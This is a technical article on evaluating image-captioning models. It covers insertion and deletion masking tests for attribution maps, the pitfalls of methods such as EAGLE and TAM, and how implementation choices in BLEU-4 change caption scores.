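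A more serious doubt concerns Guided Backpropagation. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) cites a sanity check by Adebayo and others, which tests whether a map depends on the model it is supposed to explain. Guided Backpropagation and its variants appear to fail, because their maps are insensitive to the model's weights. Yet Guided Backpropagation and a method built on it were two of the three winners in the captioning test.

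Sun and colleagues knew about this failure and sensibly concluded that researchers should judge methods by several criteria. The result also exposes a gap in the masking test. Almost any captioning model needs the outline of a hydrant to write "hydrant", so an edge detector could rank regions fairly well without any access to the model. A good deletion score shows that the highly ranked regions matter to the model, but not that the ranking was derived from the model. An edge detector would therefore make a useful second baseline beside the random ranking.

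### Full curves on recent models

Chen and colleagues reported insertion and deletion scores for captions when they introduced EAGLE, the search method described earlier. They asked LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 to describe COCO images in one factual sentence of at most 20 words. They then explained the captions at three levels: the whole caption, the image-sensitive tokens, and single words for objects that have boxes in COCO. EAGLE ranks superpixels and colours the map by how much each newly added superpixel changes the search value. A superpixel that hardly changes this value gets nearly the same score as the one before it.

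They compared EAGLE with three other methods. LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM and works on token probabilities. IGOS++, which Xing and colleagues adapted to these models, uses gradients to refine a mask. Token Activation Maps (TAM) can explain only one token at a time. Each cell of the table gives the insertion score and then the deletion score, except in the last column, which gives the running time per caption and per word.

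| Model | Method | Whole caption | Sensitive tokens | Single words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 / 0.532 | 0.412 / 0.412 | 0.406 / 0.404 | 15 / 17 |
| | IGOS++ | 0.529 / 0.517 | 0.410 / 0.382 | 0.409 / 0.381 | 36 / 34 |
| | TAM | – | – | 0.386 / 0.416 | – / 2 |
| | EAGLE | 0.597 / 0.455 | 0.534 / 0.281 | 0.640 / 0.205 | 258 / 283 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.498 / 0.556 | 0.354 / 0.450 | 0.342 / 0.458 | 22 / 13 |
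| | IGOS++ | 0.533 / 0.489 | 0.402 / 0.327 | 0.414 / 0.290 | 47 / 50 |
| | TAM | – | – | 0.513 / 0.280 | – / 4 |
| | EAGLE | 0.648 / 0.435 | 0.587 / 0.271 | 0.735 / 0.163 | 418 / 371 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 / 0.546 | 0.447 / 0.421 | 0.417 / 0.477 | 22 / 25 |
| | IGOS++ | 0.560 / 0.507 | 0.440 / 0.362 | 0.482 / 0.348 | 63 / 53 |
| | TAM | – | – | 0.577 / 0.317 | – / 5 |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 / 0.460 | 0.634 / 0.299 | 0.811 / 0.213 | 436 / 436 |
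| InternVL3.5 4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 / 0.624 | 0.495 / 0.510 | 0.499 / 0.504 | 54 / 41 |
| | IGOS++ | 0.627 / 0.573 | 0.509 / 0.434 | 0.519 / 0.398 | 40 / 33 |
| | TAM | – | – | 0.632 / 0.352 | – / 5 |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 / 0.465 | 0.704 / 0.304 | 0.862 / 0.171 | 804 / 377 |

EAGLE scores best in every comparison. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, LLaVA-CAM has an insertion score of 0.5298 and a deletion score of 0.5317. These scores are nearly equal, which suggests that its ranking is little better than random.

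The reason is a simple symmetry. Suppose a tester deletes regions from the top of a ranking and films the process. Played backwards, the film shows a blank image on which regions appear from the bottom of the ranking upwards. So the deletion area of any ranking equals the insertion area of the same ranking turned upside down:

$$A_{\text{del}}(\text{ranking}) = A_{\text{ins}}(\text{reversed ranking})$$

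A random ranking is just as likely as its reverse, so on average its insertion and deletion areas are equal. For a good ranking, the insertion area should be well above the deletion area. The gap measures how much more damage it does to hide regions from the top of the list than from the bottom. For LLaVA-CAM on LLaVA-1.5, the gap is within 0.003 of zero at all three levels.

On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, LLaVA-CAM's gap is negative, reaching −0.116 for single words. This means that hiding the regions ranked least important hurt the model's performance more than hiding those ranked most important. TAM's gap is also negative on LLaVA-1.5, but on the other three models its gaps are 0.23 to 0.28 and it takes about five seconds or less. EAGLE's gaps on those three models are more than twice as large, but it takes over 80 times as long.

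The symmetry holds only if both tests use the same regions, score and fill. If the tester blacks out regions to delete them but inserts them into a blurred copy, the copy already contains a red smudge. The insertion curve might then start at 0.40 instead of 0.10, and even a random ranking would appear to have a positive gap. Chen and colleagues don't state which fill they used. Different fills could have hidden a real gap for LLaVA-CAM, but only by cancelling it almost exactly at three levels, which seems unlikely.

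An average gap of zero could also come from a mixture of good maps and maps that rank the regions in reverse order. Testing a random ranking on the same captions, and reporting the spread across images, would help to tell whether this is the case. The published comparison includes only the competing methods.

The gaps also grow as the target narrows. For EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5, the gap is 0.14 for the whole caption, 0.25 for the sensitive tokens and 0.43 for single object words. This fits the dilution described earlier. A gap of 0.14 is therefore a much weaker result for object words than for whole captions.

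### When the method searches for the test score

EAGLE's lead has a less flattering explanation too. Let $P(S)$ be the sum of the $n$ target tokens' probabilities when only the patches in $S$ are visible. Let $V$ be the set of all $N$ patches, and $S_r$ the first $r$ patches in the ranking. EAGLE gives $S_r$ the value $P(S_r) + n - P(V \setminus S_r)$. Chen and colleagues state their aim as the highest total of these values over the whole ranking, and that total is

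$$\sum_{r=1}^{N}\big[P(S_r) + n - P(V\setminus S_r)\big] \approx Nn\,(1 + A_{\text{ins}} - A_{\text{del}})$$

when the areas use the mean token probability. $P(S_r)$ is a point on the insertion curve and $P(V \setminus S_r)$ is a point on the deletion curve. So EAGLE searches for the ranking with the largest gap between its insertion and deletion scores, and the evaluation then reports that its insertion and deletion scores are good. The search is greedy, so it may miss the best ranking, but it has seen the exam questions and the other methods mostly haven't.

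Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much this matters. They removed one half of EAGLE's value at a time, on Qwen2.5-VL 7B captions:

| What the search uses | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the patches only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Effect of showing the patches only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each half mainly improves its own test. The experiment also allows a fairer comparison, because each half can be judged on the test it did not optimize for. EAGLE's search based on removal scores 0.618 on the insertion test, which still beats the best competing method's 0.561. But its search based on showing patches scores 0.525 on the deletion test, where lower is better, which is worse than IGOS++'s 0.507.

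Still, if faithfulness just means that the target's probability falls when the top regions are removed and recovers when they are restored, it makes sense to search for those regions directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that their results indicate a potential upper bound for attribution, and the results are probably most useful as a benchmark for faster methods. It's harder to accept them as proof that EAGLE explains the captioning model better. With dozens of candidate patches at each step and thousands of model runs, a search can also pick up combinations that raise the probability because of some quirk in how the model reacts to the fill.

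The obvious remedy is to use different masks for the search and the test. A tester could search with black patches and test with blur, or search over superpixels and test over squares. If the advantage remains, it's less likely to come from quirks of a particular mask.

*Tracing the Evidence* raises a similar worry, because its rescaling of image scores against text scores, described earlier, relies on changes in the probability of the response, which the test also measures. This could help the method in a test that ranks image and text together, but not in one that ranks image tokens alone, because the rescaling multiplies every image score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. On MMStar, a benchmark of visual questions, the method scores 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion with images alone, against 0.563 and 0.384 for the best of seven competitors. The lead is smaller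 than EAGLE's but easier to interpret, although the responses were worked answers to questions and not captions.

### Pictures unlike any photograph

Every masking test feeds the model pictures that nobody photographed. Captioning models learn from whole images, so when the probability of "hydrant" falls, the cause may be the missing hydrant or the grey holes in the lawn. Models do notice the holes. In one of the examples from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL was looking for a truck in a partly masked photograph and reported "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". (This suggests that the fill was black, at least in that experiment.)

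*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes figures that show the problem. The researchers rewarded a model during training when its maps fell inside boxes that people had drawn, so they needed a map that was fast to compute. In each attention layer, an image token adds a vector to the state from which the model predicts the next word. Their map measures how far each vector points towards the target word and sums the results over all heads and layers. It ignores indirect influence, and they acknowledge that it may not be the most faithful one available.

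They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL 3B with 1,000 images from each of three datasets, deleting or inserting 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. They put the results on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\ell(\text{masked}) - \ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(\text{original}) - \ell(\text{blank})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the mean log-likelihood of the model's own output. A score of 100 means the mask did no harm, and 0 means the model did no better than with a blank image. The table shows results for COCO and for OpenPSG, a collection of annotated scenes. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for Transformers.

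| Method | COCO deletion at 5, 15, 30% | COCO insertion at 5, 15, 30% | OpenPSG insertion at 5, 15, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 71.0, 59.5, 50.3 | 0.1, 14.4, 45.2 | −2.7, 9.2, 35.9 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4, 64.2, 52.9 | −0.1, 12.1, 45.7 | −11.8, 3.9, 39.7 |
| TAM | 83.9, 79.3, 73.3 | 0.0, 23.5, 45.2 | −3.7, 8.4, 30.9 |
| Raw attention | 84.4, 78.9, 73.5 | −0.1, −0.1, 16.0 | −7.1, −6.5, 10.6 |

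In the COCO deletion test, the new map is best at all three mask sizes. Each map took 2.6 seconds, including the time to generate the answer, compared with 4.5 for AttnLRP and 5.6 for TAM. The insertion results are more mixed. At 5% on OpenPSG, every score is unexpectedly negative, which means the model's original text was less probable when the model was shown the pixels ranked as most important than when it was shown nothing.

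This should not happen if those pixels were evidence for the text. Most likely, a few specks on a blank canvas form a confusing picture, and the model interprets them as something else. On COCO, no method recovers more than 0.1 points at 5%, so the insertion test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one at that size.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the size of the mask. On OpenPSG, AttnLRP has the worst insertion score at 5% and the best at 30%. The deletion and insertion tests also give different results. On COCO, TAM is hardly better than raw attention in the deletion test, but inserting 15% of the pixels recovers 23.5 points with TAM and none with raw attention. A paper that reported only one of these results could make TAM look either weak or strong.

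Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Rong and others that a mask can also leak information through its shape. If a tester covers a hydrant and nothing else, the masked region has the outline of a hydrant, and the model may still write the word. The map then gets a worse deletion score because it is precise. Rong and others proposed replacing each hidden pixel with an average of its neighbours, plus some noise, to blur the boundary of the masked region.

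Region size seems to matter less, at least within the range that Chen and colleagues tried. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, going from 36 patches to 64 raised EAGLE's insertion score from 0.687 to 0.701. The deletion score showed no trend, at 0.459 with 36 patches, 0.451 with 50 and 0.460 with 64. Using 64 patches required about three times as many model runs as using 36. Because the experiment changed the patches for only one method, it doesn't show whether small patches favour fine-grained methods over coarse ones, which is the doubt about Sun and colleagues' test.

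A random ranking controls for some of the strangeness of masked images, because it uses the same fill on the same share of the image. It doesn't control for the mask's shape, since random patches scatter holes across the whole scene, while a good map usually covers one compact area. A tighter control would move the map's mask to another part of the image without changing its shape.

### Smaller masks and several fills

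One answer to the strangeness of masked pictures is to mask less. Liang and colleagues keep the original prefix in place and measure the change in the log-probability of one object word. They plot the whole curve, but the scores that they tabulate are for hiding or restoring only the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels. Their justification for such small masks comes from calculus. If $s(I)$ is the log-probability for image $I$ and $\delta$ is a small change to the image, then

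$$s(I + \delta) \approx s(I) + \langle \nabla s(I), \delta \rangle$$

so each region contributes to the change roughly in proportion to the model's sensitivity there. With large masks, the approximation fails, the picture stops resembling a photograph, and the probability may already be so low that further masking has no effect.

They compared their method with TAM and with CAM, an older method related to Grad-CAM, on COCO words and four models. On Qwen2-VL 2B, hiding the top 10% of pixels lowered the word's log-probability by 1.21 with their map, 0.94 with TAM and 0.87 with CAM, which made the word about 3.3, 2.6 and 2.4 times less likely, respectively. Their map had the largest effect for every model at all three mask sizes.

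The insertion results support the choice of small masks. On the same model, their map scored 0.21 higher than TAM when the tester restored 10% of the pixels, but only 0.03 higher at 30%. By that point, the pixels restored using either map included most of what the model needed. The area under the whole curve would have hidden the larger gap at 10%.

One weakness in this justification is that the calculus requires any change to a pixel to be small, but a mask over 10% of an image completely replaces the pixels it covers. The justification also fits only the deletion test. Deleting 10% of an image leaves nine-tenths of the photograph, whereas inserting 10% produces an image that is nine-tenths fill, the kind on which Gong and colleagues obtained negative scores. Small masks therefore make deletion more trustworthy than insertion.

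In these results, restoring pixels also changes a word's probability by a larger factor than removing them, and no choice of mask size will remove this difference. On InternVL3 2B, restoring the top 30% of pixels to an empty image made the word about 290 times more likely, while removing them from the full image made it only about 19 times less likely. The rest of the scene probably makes up for part of the loss. For example, a kerb and a lawn might keep "hydrant" fairly probable after the hydrant is removed. A shallow deletion curve may therefore mean that the evidence is spread out, even if the map correctly identifies the most important regions. For this reason, it is worth reporting both the restoration and deletion tests.

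Another option is to repeat the comparison with several fills and check whether the methods stay in the same order. If one map beats another with black, blur and the average colour, no single fill can account for the result. This takes little extra computation because the maps stay the same and only the scoring is repeated. With five steps, three fills and both tests, each map needs about 30 passes through the model, compared with the 2,080 that EAGLE uses to make one map from 64 patches. Liang and colleagues don't specify their fill either, so readers can't tell how much their ranking of the methods depends on it.

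### Retraining on masked images

The most thorough solution is to train a model on masked images. Wang and colleagues describe a way to do this called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and others proposed. The tester computes an importance map for every training and validation image, covers the highest-ranked regions, and trains a new model on the covered images. If the new model performs much worse, those regions held information that the task requires. The drop can't come from the masks being unlike the training data, because the training images were masked too.

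This takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues trained on 110,000 COCO images. Computing one map per image would take about 330 days on a single machine at EAGLE's speed on LLaVA-1.5, and about 20 days even with LLaVA-CAM. The tester must then train a new model for every method and every mask size. Comparing four methods and a random baseline at three sizes means 15 training runs, which might be feasible for an LSTM captioner but would require far more computation for a multimodal language model with billions of parameters.

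The procedure is harder to apply to captions than to class labels, because there is no single obvious map to compute for each image. If the tester hides the evidence for "hydrant", the model can still learn "grass" and "field" from the same image, so overall caption quality may barely change. Retraining also worsens the leak through the mask's shape, because a model trained on thousands of hydrant-shaped holes paired with captions about hydrants can learn to predict "hydrant" from the holes.

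The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Take the captioner from the earlier example, which wrote "a red fire hydrant" whenever it detected mown grass. A faithful map marks the grass. If the tester covers the grass in every training image and trains again, the new model can learn to recognise the hydrants themselves. Its captions are then as good as before, so the faithful map scores badly even though it correctly showed what the original model used.

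## Computing BLEU-4 for a caption

BLEU-4 is one way to score the new caption that a model writes for a masked image. Two programs without bugs can give the same caption different BLEU-4 scores, such as 0 and 0.5, because BLEU-4 is not a single fixed measure.

BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM designed it for machine translation. The bibliography *N-Gram Matching Metrics* lists their first report under September 2001, but most people cite the 2002 conference paper. BLEU compares a system's translations with human ones and gives one score for a whole test set, typically a few thousand sentences. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) writes that BLEU succeeded because it is easy to compute, is largely independent of the language, and agrees reasonably well with human judges.

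Captioning researchers borrowed BLEU and other translation metrics, and soon had trouble comparing results because their implementations differed. In 2015 Chen and colleagues, who collected the COCO captions, set up a shared evaluation server to fix this. Researchers upload their models' captions, and the server compares them with private human captions, so that nobody can tune a model to them. It returns BLEU-1 through BLEU-4 and three other metrics.

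### The formula

BLEU starts from a precision. For each length $n$ from 1 to 4, the program lists every run of $n$ consecutive words (an n-gram) in the model's captions and finds the share that also occur in the reference captions:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{g} \min\big(h_i(g),\ \max_j r_{ij}(g)\big)}{\sum_i \sum_{g} h_i(g)}$$

Here $i$ runs over the images and $g$ over the different n-grams of length $n$ in the model's caption for image $i$. The n-gram $g$ appears $h_i(g)$ times in that caption and $r_{ij}(g)$ times in reference $j$. Taking the minimum, known as clipping, stops a model from earning credit by repeating a common word. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the BLEU program in a popular Python library, includes the standard example, a sentence consisting of "the" seven times. One reference contains "the" twice and the other once, so only two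 of the seven count, and $p_1$ is 2/7.

A precision can't detect what a caption leaves out. "The beach" would score perfectly on one-word and two-word runs for any beach photograph whose references contain the phrase. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty,

$$B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the total length of the model's captions and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting one reference per image. The COCO server uses whichever reference is closest in length to the model's caption. A two-word caption with a closest reference of six words gets a penalty of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Long captions get no penalty, though their extra words lower the precisions unless they match something.

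BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions, times the penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU-4 averages scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, though people often take the 4 to mean that it counts only four-word runs. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fooling captioning models with altered pixels, describes BLEU-4 as dealing with "four-word phrases", although its formula averages all four lengths.

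The difference is large in practice. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored it as if a model had written it. For smaller $n$, BLEU-$n$ has the same form but takes an $n$-th root, so $B\,p_n$ equals $(\text{BLEU-}n)^n$ divided by $(\text{BLEU-}(n{-}1))^{n-1}$. The published scores can therefore be used to estimate the share of matching runs. The shares in the table assume a brevity penalty of 1, and a value below 1 would make them a little higher.

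| Length of run | BLEU-n, 5 references | Share of runs matched | BLEU-n, 40 references | Share of runs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.663 | 66% | 0.880 | 88% |
| 2 words | 0.469 | 33% | 0.744 | 63% |
| 3 words | 0.321 | 15% | 0.603 | 40% |
| 4 words | 0.217 | 7% | 0.471 | 22% |

With five references, human captions have a BLEU-4 of 0.217, although only about 7% of their four-word sequences occur in the other people's captions. The score is higher because BLEU-4 also counts matching sequences of one to three words.

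The common description is partly true, because the score is most sensitive to the longest runs. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and one percentage point is a large proportional change when only 7% of four-word runs match. Raising that share by one point improves the score about as much as raising the share of matching single words by ten points. If no four-word run matches, the whole product is zero.

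### A correct caption that scores zero

Suppose a model captions a photograph "a dog runs on the beach", and the two reference captions are "a dog runs along the beach" and "a brown dog is running on the beach".

| Length of run | Found in a reference | Not found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | a, dog, runs, on, the, beach | – | 6/6 |
| 2 words | a dog, dog runs, on the, the beach | runs on | 4/5 |
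| 3 words | a dog runs, on the beach | dog runs on, runs on the | 2/4 |
| 4 words | – | a dog runs on, dog runs on the, runs on the beach | 0/3 |

The caption has six words and so does the closer reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. The score is

$$\text{BLEU-4} = 1 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{6}\times\tfrac{4}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{4}\times\tfrac{0}{3}\right)^{1/4} = 0$$

The caption is correct, and every word in it appears in a reference. However, "runs" comes from the first reference and "on" from the second, so the pair "runs on" appears in neither. The caption is so short that every four-word sequence in it contains that pair. None of these sequences matches a reference, so the caption gets the same score as gibberish.

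### Pooling or averaging

Papineni and colleagues' design mostly avoids this problem by adding up the counts for the whole test set before dividing. Suppose the test set has a second image, and the model's caption for it, "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", is identical to one of the references. That caption has 11 words, and all its runs of words match. The pooled precisions for the two images are 17/17, 14/15, 11/13 and 8/11, which give a BLEU-4 of 0.87. Scoring each caption separately and averaging gives (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5.

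Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. Pooling gives long captions more weight, because they contain more runs, and lets a match in one caption make up for a miss in another. Averaging gives every image the same weight, including those whose captions score zero. The gap can be smaller, and the average can be the higher of the two. In a two-sentence example by Lee and colleagues, the pooled score is 0.592 and the average is 0.622.

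The usual code for COCO makes it easy to confuse the pooled BLEU-4 score with the average of the scores for individual images. pycocoevalcap's *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation*, a Python 3 version of the original evaluation code, returns the pooled scores and a list of scores for each image. The average of that list differs from the pooled score, but someone could reasonably label either one "COCO BLEU-4".

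Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences because long runs of words rarely match. Post notes that zero counts are rare in a large test set, and that most choices about how to handle them hardly matter there. For a single caption, these choices can determine the score, which is a problem when comparing captions of the same photograph.

### Smoothing

Smoothing means replacing a zero count with something small so that the product doesn't vanish. Lin and Och proposed one of the simplest rules in 2004, which is to add one to the numerator and the denominator of every precision except the first. For the dog caption, this gives

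$$\left(\tfrac{6}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} = 0.125^{1/4} \approx 0.595$$

Other rules give widely different scores. The table shows the results of five of them for the dog caption. The formulas come from pycocoevalcap and from the scoring code (*bleu.py*) in SacreBLEU, a tool that Post released to make BLEU scores comparable.

| Treatment of the zero | Four-word precision used | BLEU-4 |
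|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| COCO toolkit: add $10^{-15}$ to the matches | about $3\times10^{-16}$ | 0.0001 |
| Floor: count 0.1 of a match | 0.033 | 0.340 |
| Exponential: count half a match | 0.167 | 0.508 |
| Add one, for runs of two words or more | 0.25 | 0.595 |

The COCO toolkit's tiny constant keeps the arithmetic from failing, but it is too small to count as smoothing. SacreBLEU uses the exponential rule by default, which counts the first n-gram length with no matches as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. With their default settings, the two programs therefore return 0.0001 and the equivalent of 0.508 for the same good caption.

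Adding one also changes the scores of captions that have no zeros. In Lee and colleagues' examples, the score of a longer sentence that matches its reference at all four n-gram lengths rises from 0.412 to 0.445 with this rule, while the floor and exponential rules do not change it.

Captions of fewer than four words contain no four-word runs. With SacreBLEU's default settings such a caption scores 0, even if it is identical to a reference, because the exponential rule only applies when there is at least one run to count. SacreBLEU's "effective order" option averages over only the lengths that the caption contains, and the program prints a warning if a user scores a single sentence without it. (The option doesn't raise the dog caption's score under "no smoothing", because that caption does have four-word runs.) The add-one rule gives different results in different programs. SacreBLEU turns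 a precision of 0/0 into 1/1, while Lee and colleagues' code sets the denominator to at least one before adding one, which gives 1/2.

### How many references, and which length

Every additional reference gives a caption more chances to match. With add-one smoothing, the dog caption scores 0.485 against "a dog runs along the beach" alone and 0.324 against "a brown dog is running on the beach" alone. The second score is lower partly because that reference has eight words, which lowers the brevity penalty to 0.72. With both references, the caption scores 0.595.

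Suppose one more person describes the scene, and their caption, "a dog runs on the sand", becomes a third reference. It contains "runs on", so two of the three four-word sequences now match. The smoothed score rises to 0.931 and the unsmoothed score rises from 0 to 0.904, although the caption being scored and the photograph are the same as before.

The effect doesn't average out over a large test set, since extra references can only add matches. Post scored one English–Finnish translation system with one reference per sentence and then with two, and the score rose from 22.04 to 25.25 on the 0 to 100 scale. In COCO, using 40 references instead of 5 more than doubled the score of the human captions, from 0.217 to 0.471. The images with 40 references are a random sample of the test set, so the extra references must account for nearly all of the rise. A BLEU-4 of 0.3 would therefore be higher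 than the human captions' score with 5 references but well below it with 40.

When a caption has several references, the brevity penalty depends on which reference length is used. The scoring code in pycocoevalcap supports the length closest to the caption's, the shortest and the average, and its BLEU wrapper selects the closest. SacreBLEU and the code from Lee and colleagues also use the closest, and all three choose the shorter length in a tie. The dog caption's two references have an average length of 7, so using the average would lower its smoothed score from 0.595 to 0.503.

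### Punctuation and capital letters

Before counting, the scoring program has to divide the caption and the references into words. It does this by its own rules, independently of the tokens the captioning model generates. The COCO server uses the Stanford PTBTokenizer from CoreNLP 3.4.1 and then removes punctuation. SacreBLEU's default tokenizer, 13a, keeps punctuation as separate units.

Keeping or removing the full stop can change the score considerably. Suppose that the dog caption and both references each begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop. If the program removes punctuation, the unsmoothed score is still 0. If it keeps the full stop, the caption gains one run of each length, and all four match: ".", "beach .", "the beach ." and, because of the second reference, "on the beach .". The precisions become 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4. These equal the add-one precisions, so the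 score is 0.595 without smoothing.

Mismatched formats lower the score. If the model writes "A dog runs on the beach." but the references are stored in lower case without punctuation, both the "A" and the full stop fail to match. SacreBLEU's defaults then give 30.7, compared with 50.8 when both sides have the same format. A multimodal language model that writes capitalized, punctuated sentences could score below an older captioner for this reason alone.

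SacreBLEU keeps capital letters unless the user asks for lower case. The scoring code in pycocoevalcap compares words exactly as it receives them, so any lower-casing has to happen earlier, during tokenization. Chen and colleagues describe tokenization without mentioning case.

These effects are smaller over a whole test set than in a single caption, but they are not negligible. Post took the output of one translation system in 12 language directions and changed only how he processed the text. This changed the scores by about one point on average and by 1.8 points for German to English, which is more than the improvement reported in many papers. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the German–English score under the standard tokenizer. He also replaced rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the references, which is an easy mistake to make when a model has a limited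 vocabulary. For English to Finnish, this inflated the score from 22.2 to 25.4 because placeholders match each other.

### What to report

Post tried to work out which settings seven well-known translation papers had used and couldn't tell for four of them. He proposed that the scoring program should receive plain text and do all the processing of the references itself, so that users couldn't choose the settings. The COCO server also works this way, which is the main reason its scores are comparable with each other.

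| Setting | COCO toolkit | SacreBLEU, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Test-set score | Pooled counts, plus a list of scores per image | Pooled counts |
| Zero matches | Tiny constant, in effect no smoothing | Exponential smoothing |
| Reference length | Closest | Closest |
| Punctuation | Removed | Kept as separate units |
| Capital letters | Depends on the tokenizing step | Kept |
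| Dog caption, lower case, no full stop | 0.0001 | 50.8 |

BLEU-4 is reported on either a 0-to-1 scale, as in COCO, or a 0-to-100 scale. A gain of "one point" normally means 0.01 on the COCO scale, and a table that lists 0.217 next to 25.3 has mixed the two scales.

SacreBLEU prints a short string with each score, such as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`, and its documentation strongly recommends including the string in papers. The string records the number of references, the case, the effective-order option, the tokenizer, the smoothing and the version. It doesn't record whether the author cleaned up the captions before scoring or averaged sentence scores afterwards.

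Authors also have to state which images they used for scoring. Post found that researchers were using two versions of one translation test set, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, often without knowing that there were two. The risk is at least as great with COCO, because its test references are private, so anyone who scores captions on their own computer has to use other images. Reporting a confidence interval also helps. SacreBLEU can calculate one by resampling the test set and rescoring it 1,000 times. For one English–German system with a score of 26.6, the 95% interval is about 0.6 points either way.

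For a captioning study, a statement like this would be enough: "We report BLEU-4 on a 0 to 1 scale, computed with pycocoevalcap. We pooled counts over 5,000 COCO validation images (image numbers attached), with five references per image. We tokenized the text with PTBTokenizer, removed punctuation and put everything in lower case. We used the closest reference length and no smoothing. The model wrote captions by always picking the most likely token." A study that reports scores for individual captions also needs to state its smoothing rule and how it treats captions with fewer than four words.

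## What BLEU-4 misses in a caption

BLEU-4 measures shared wording. Matching single words suggest that the caption mentions the right things, and matching longer runs suggest that its words come in a natural order. Over a whole test set, this is often enough to tell a better version of a model from a worse one. For the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, Vinyals and colleagues improved the *Show and Tell* model with a stronger image encoder, a narrower beam search and three other changes. Each change added 1 to 2 points of BLEU-4 on the 0-to-100 scale, for a total of 8. In a random sample of 20 images, nearly all the captions had improved too. In their experience, a better automatic score generally meant a better captioning system.

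The versions compared were closely related, though, and were all scored in the same way. BLEU-4 is much less reliable for comparing captions that differ in style, length or accuracy.

### Changing one word

Suppose a photograph has only one reference caption, "a man in a red shirt is walking two dogs under the bridge", and that caption is accurate. The table shows the unsmoothed BLEU-4 of nine other captions. The first eight differ from the reference only as described.

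| Caption | True? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "guy" instead of "man" | Yes | 0.842 |
| "a bridge" instead of "the bridge" | Yes | 0.842 |
| "horse" instead of "man" | No | 0.842 |
| "over" instead of "under" | No | 0.791 |
| "three" instead of "two" | No | 0.761 |
| "blue" instead of "red" | No | 0.761 |
| "two dogs on leads" instead of "two dogs" | Yes | 0.724 |
| "two dogs on skates" instead of "two dogs" | No | 0.724 |
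| "a guy wearing red walks a pair of dogs beneath a bridge" | Yes | 0 |

BLEU-4 gives no credit for synonyms. "Guy" lowers the score as much as "horse" does, and the full paraphrase in the last row scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Real captions can differ just as much. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) quotes two COCO captions of one image, "a shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "the pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". They mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common.

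BLEU-4 also counts all words equally. Replacing "man" with "horse" ruins the meaning but breaks no more runs than replacing "the" with "a", which hardly changes it. Stock phrases can therefore earn a high score by themselves. Anderson and colleagues give the example of "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "a giraffe standing on top of a green field". With the second caption as the reference, the first gets a BLEU-4 score of 0.41, nearly all of it from "standing on top of a".

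The false colour, count and relation all score above 0.75. The small differences between them come from the position of the changed word, not from meaning. A word in the middle of a caption belongs to four four-word runs, and the second word belongs to only two, so turning the man into a horse lowers the score less than turning his shirt blue. This leniency can hide a model's weakness. Anderson and colleagues scored the 2015 challenge entries on counts alone, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Human captions got 0.095 and random captions 0.004. The entry from Vinyals and colleagues got 0.005, although it had one of the best BLEU-4 scores in the challenge.

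Correct details lower the score when no reference mentions them. Mentioning the dogs' leads lowers it more than getting the shirt colour wrong, because the two extra words break up a matching phrase and lengthen the caption. Such mismatches are common because people choose different details. Chen and colleagues, who built the COCO server, found that people nearly always write "elephant" when there is an elephant in the picture, but use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. When a model correctly calls a room bright, often none of the references will include that word.

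The captions that mention leads and skates get the same score because BLEU-4 has no access to the image. Replacing the photograph while keeping the reference would not change any number in the table. Adding references helps raise the scores of the true captions, since another person might have written "guy" or mentioned the leads. It does much less to lower the scores of the false ones, which would keep all their existing matches.

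### Human captions score below machine captions

BLEU-4 does not measure a caption's quality. Captions by people should beat captions by the models of 2015, but with five references they scored 0.217, against 0.309 for the best challenge entry. Vinyals and colleagues report that even with 40 references, humans ranked only 13th out of 16.

Human judges disagreed with this ranking. They rated 27% of the captions from Vinyals and colleagues' model as equal to or better than a human caption, compared with 64% of the human captions. They thought a person had written 32% of the model's captions and 68% of the human ones.

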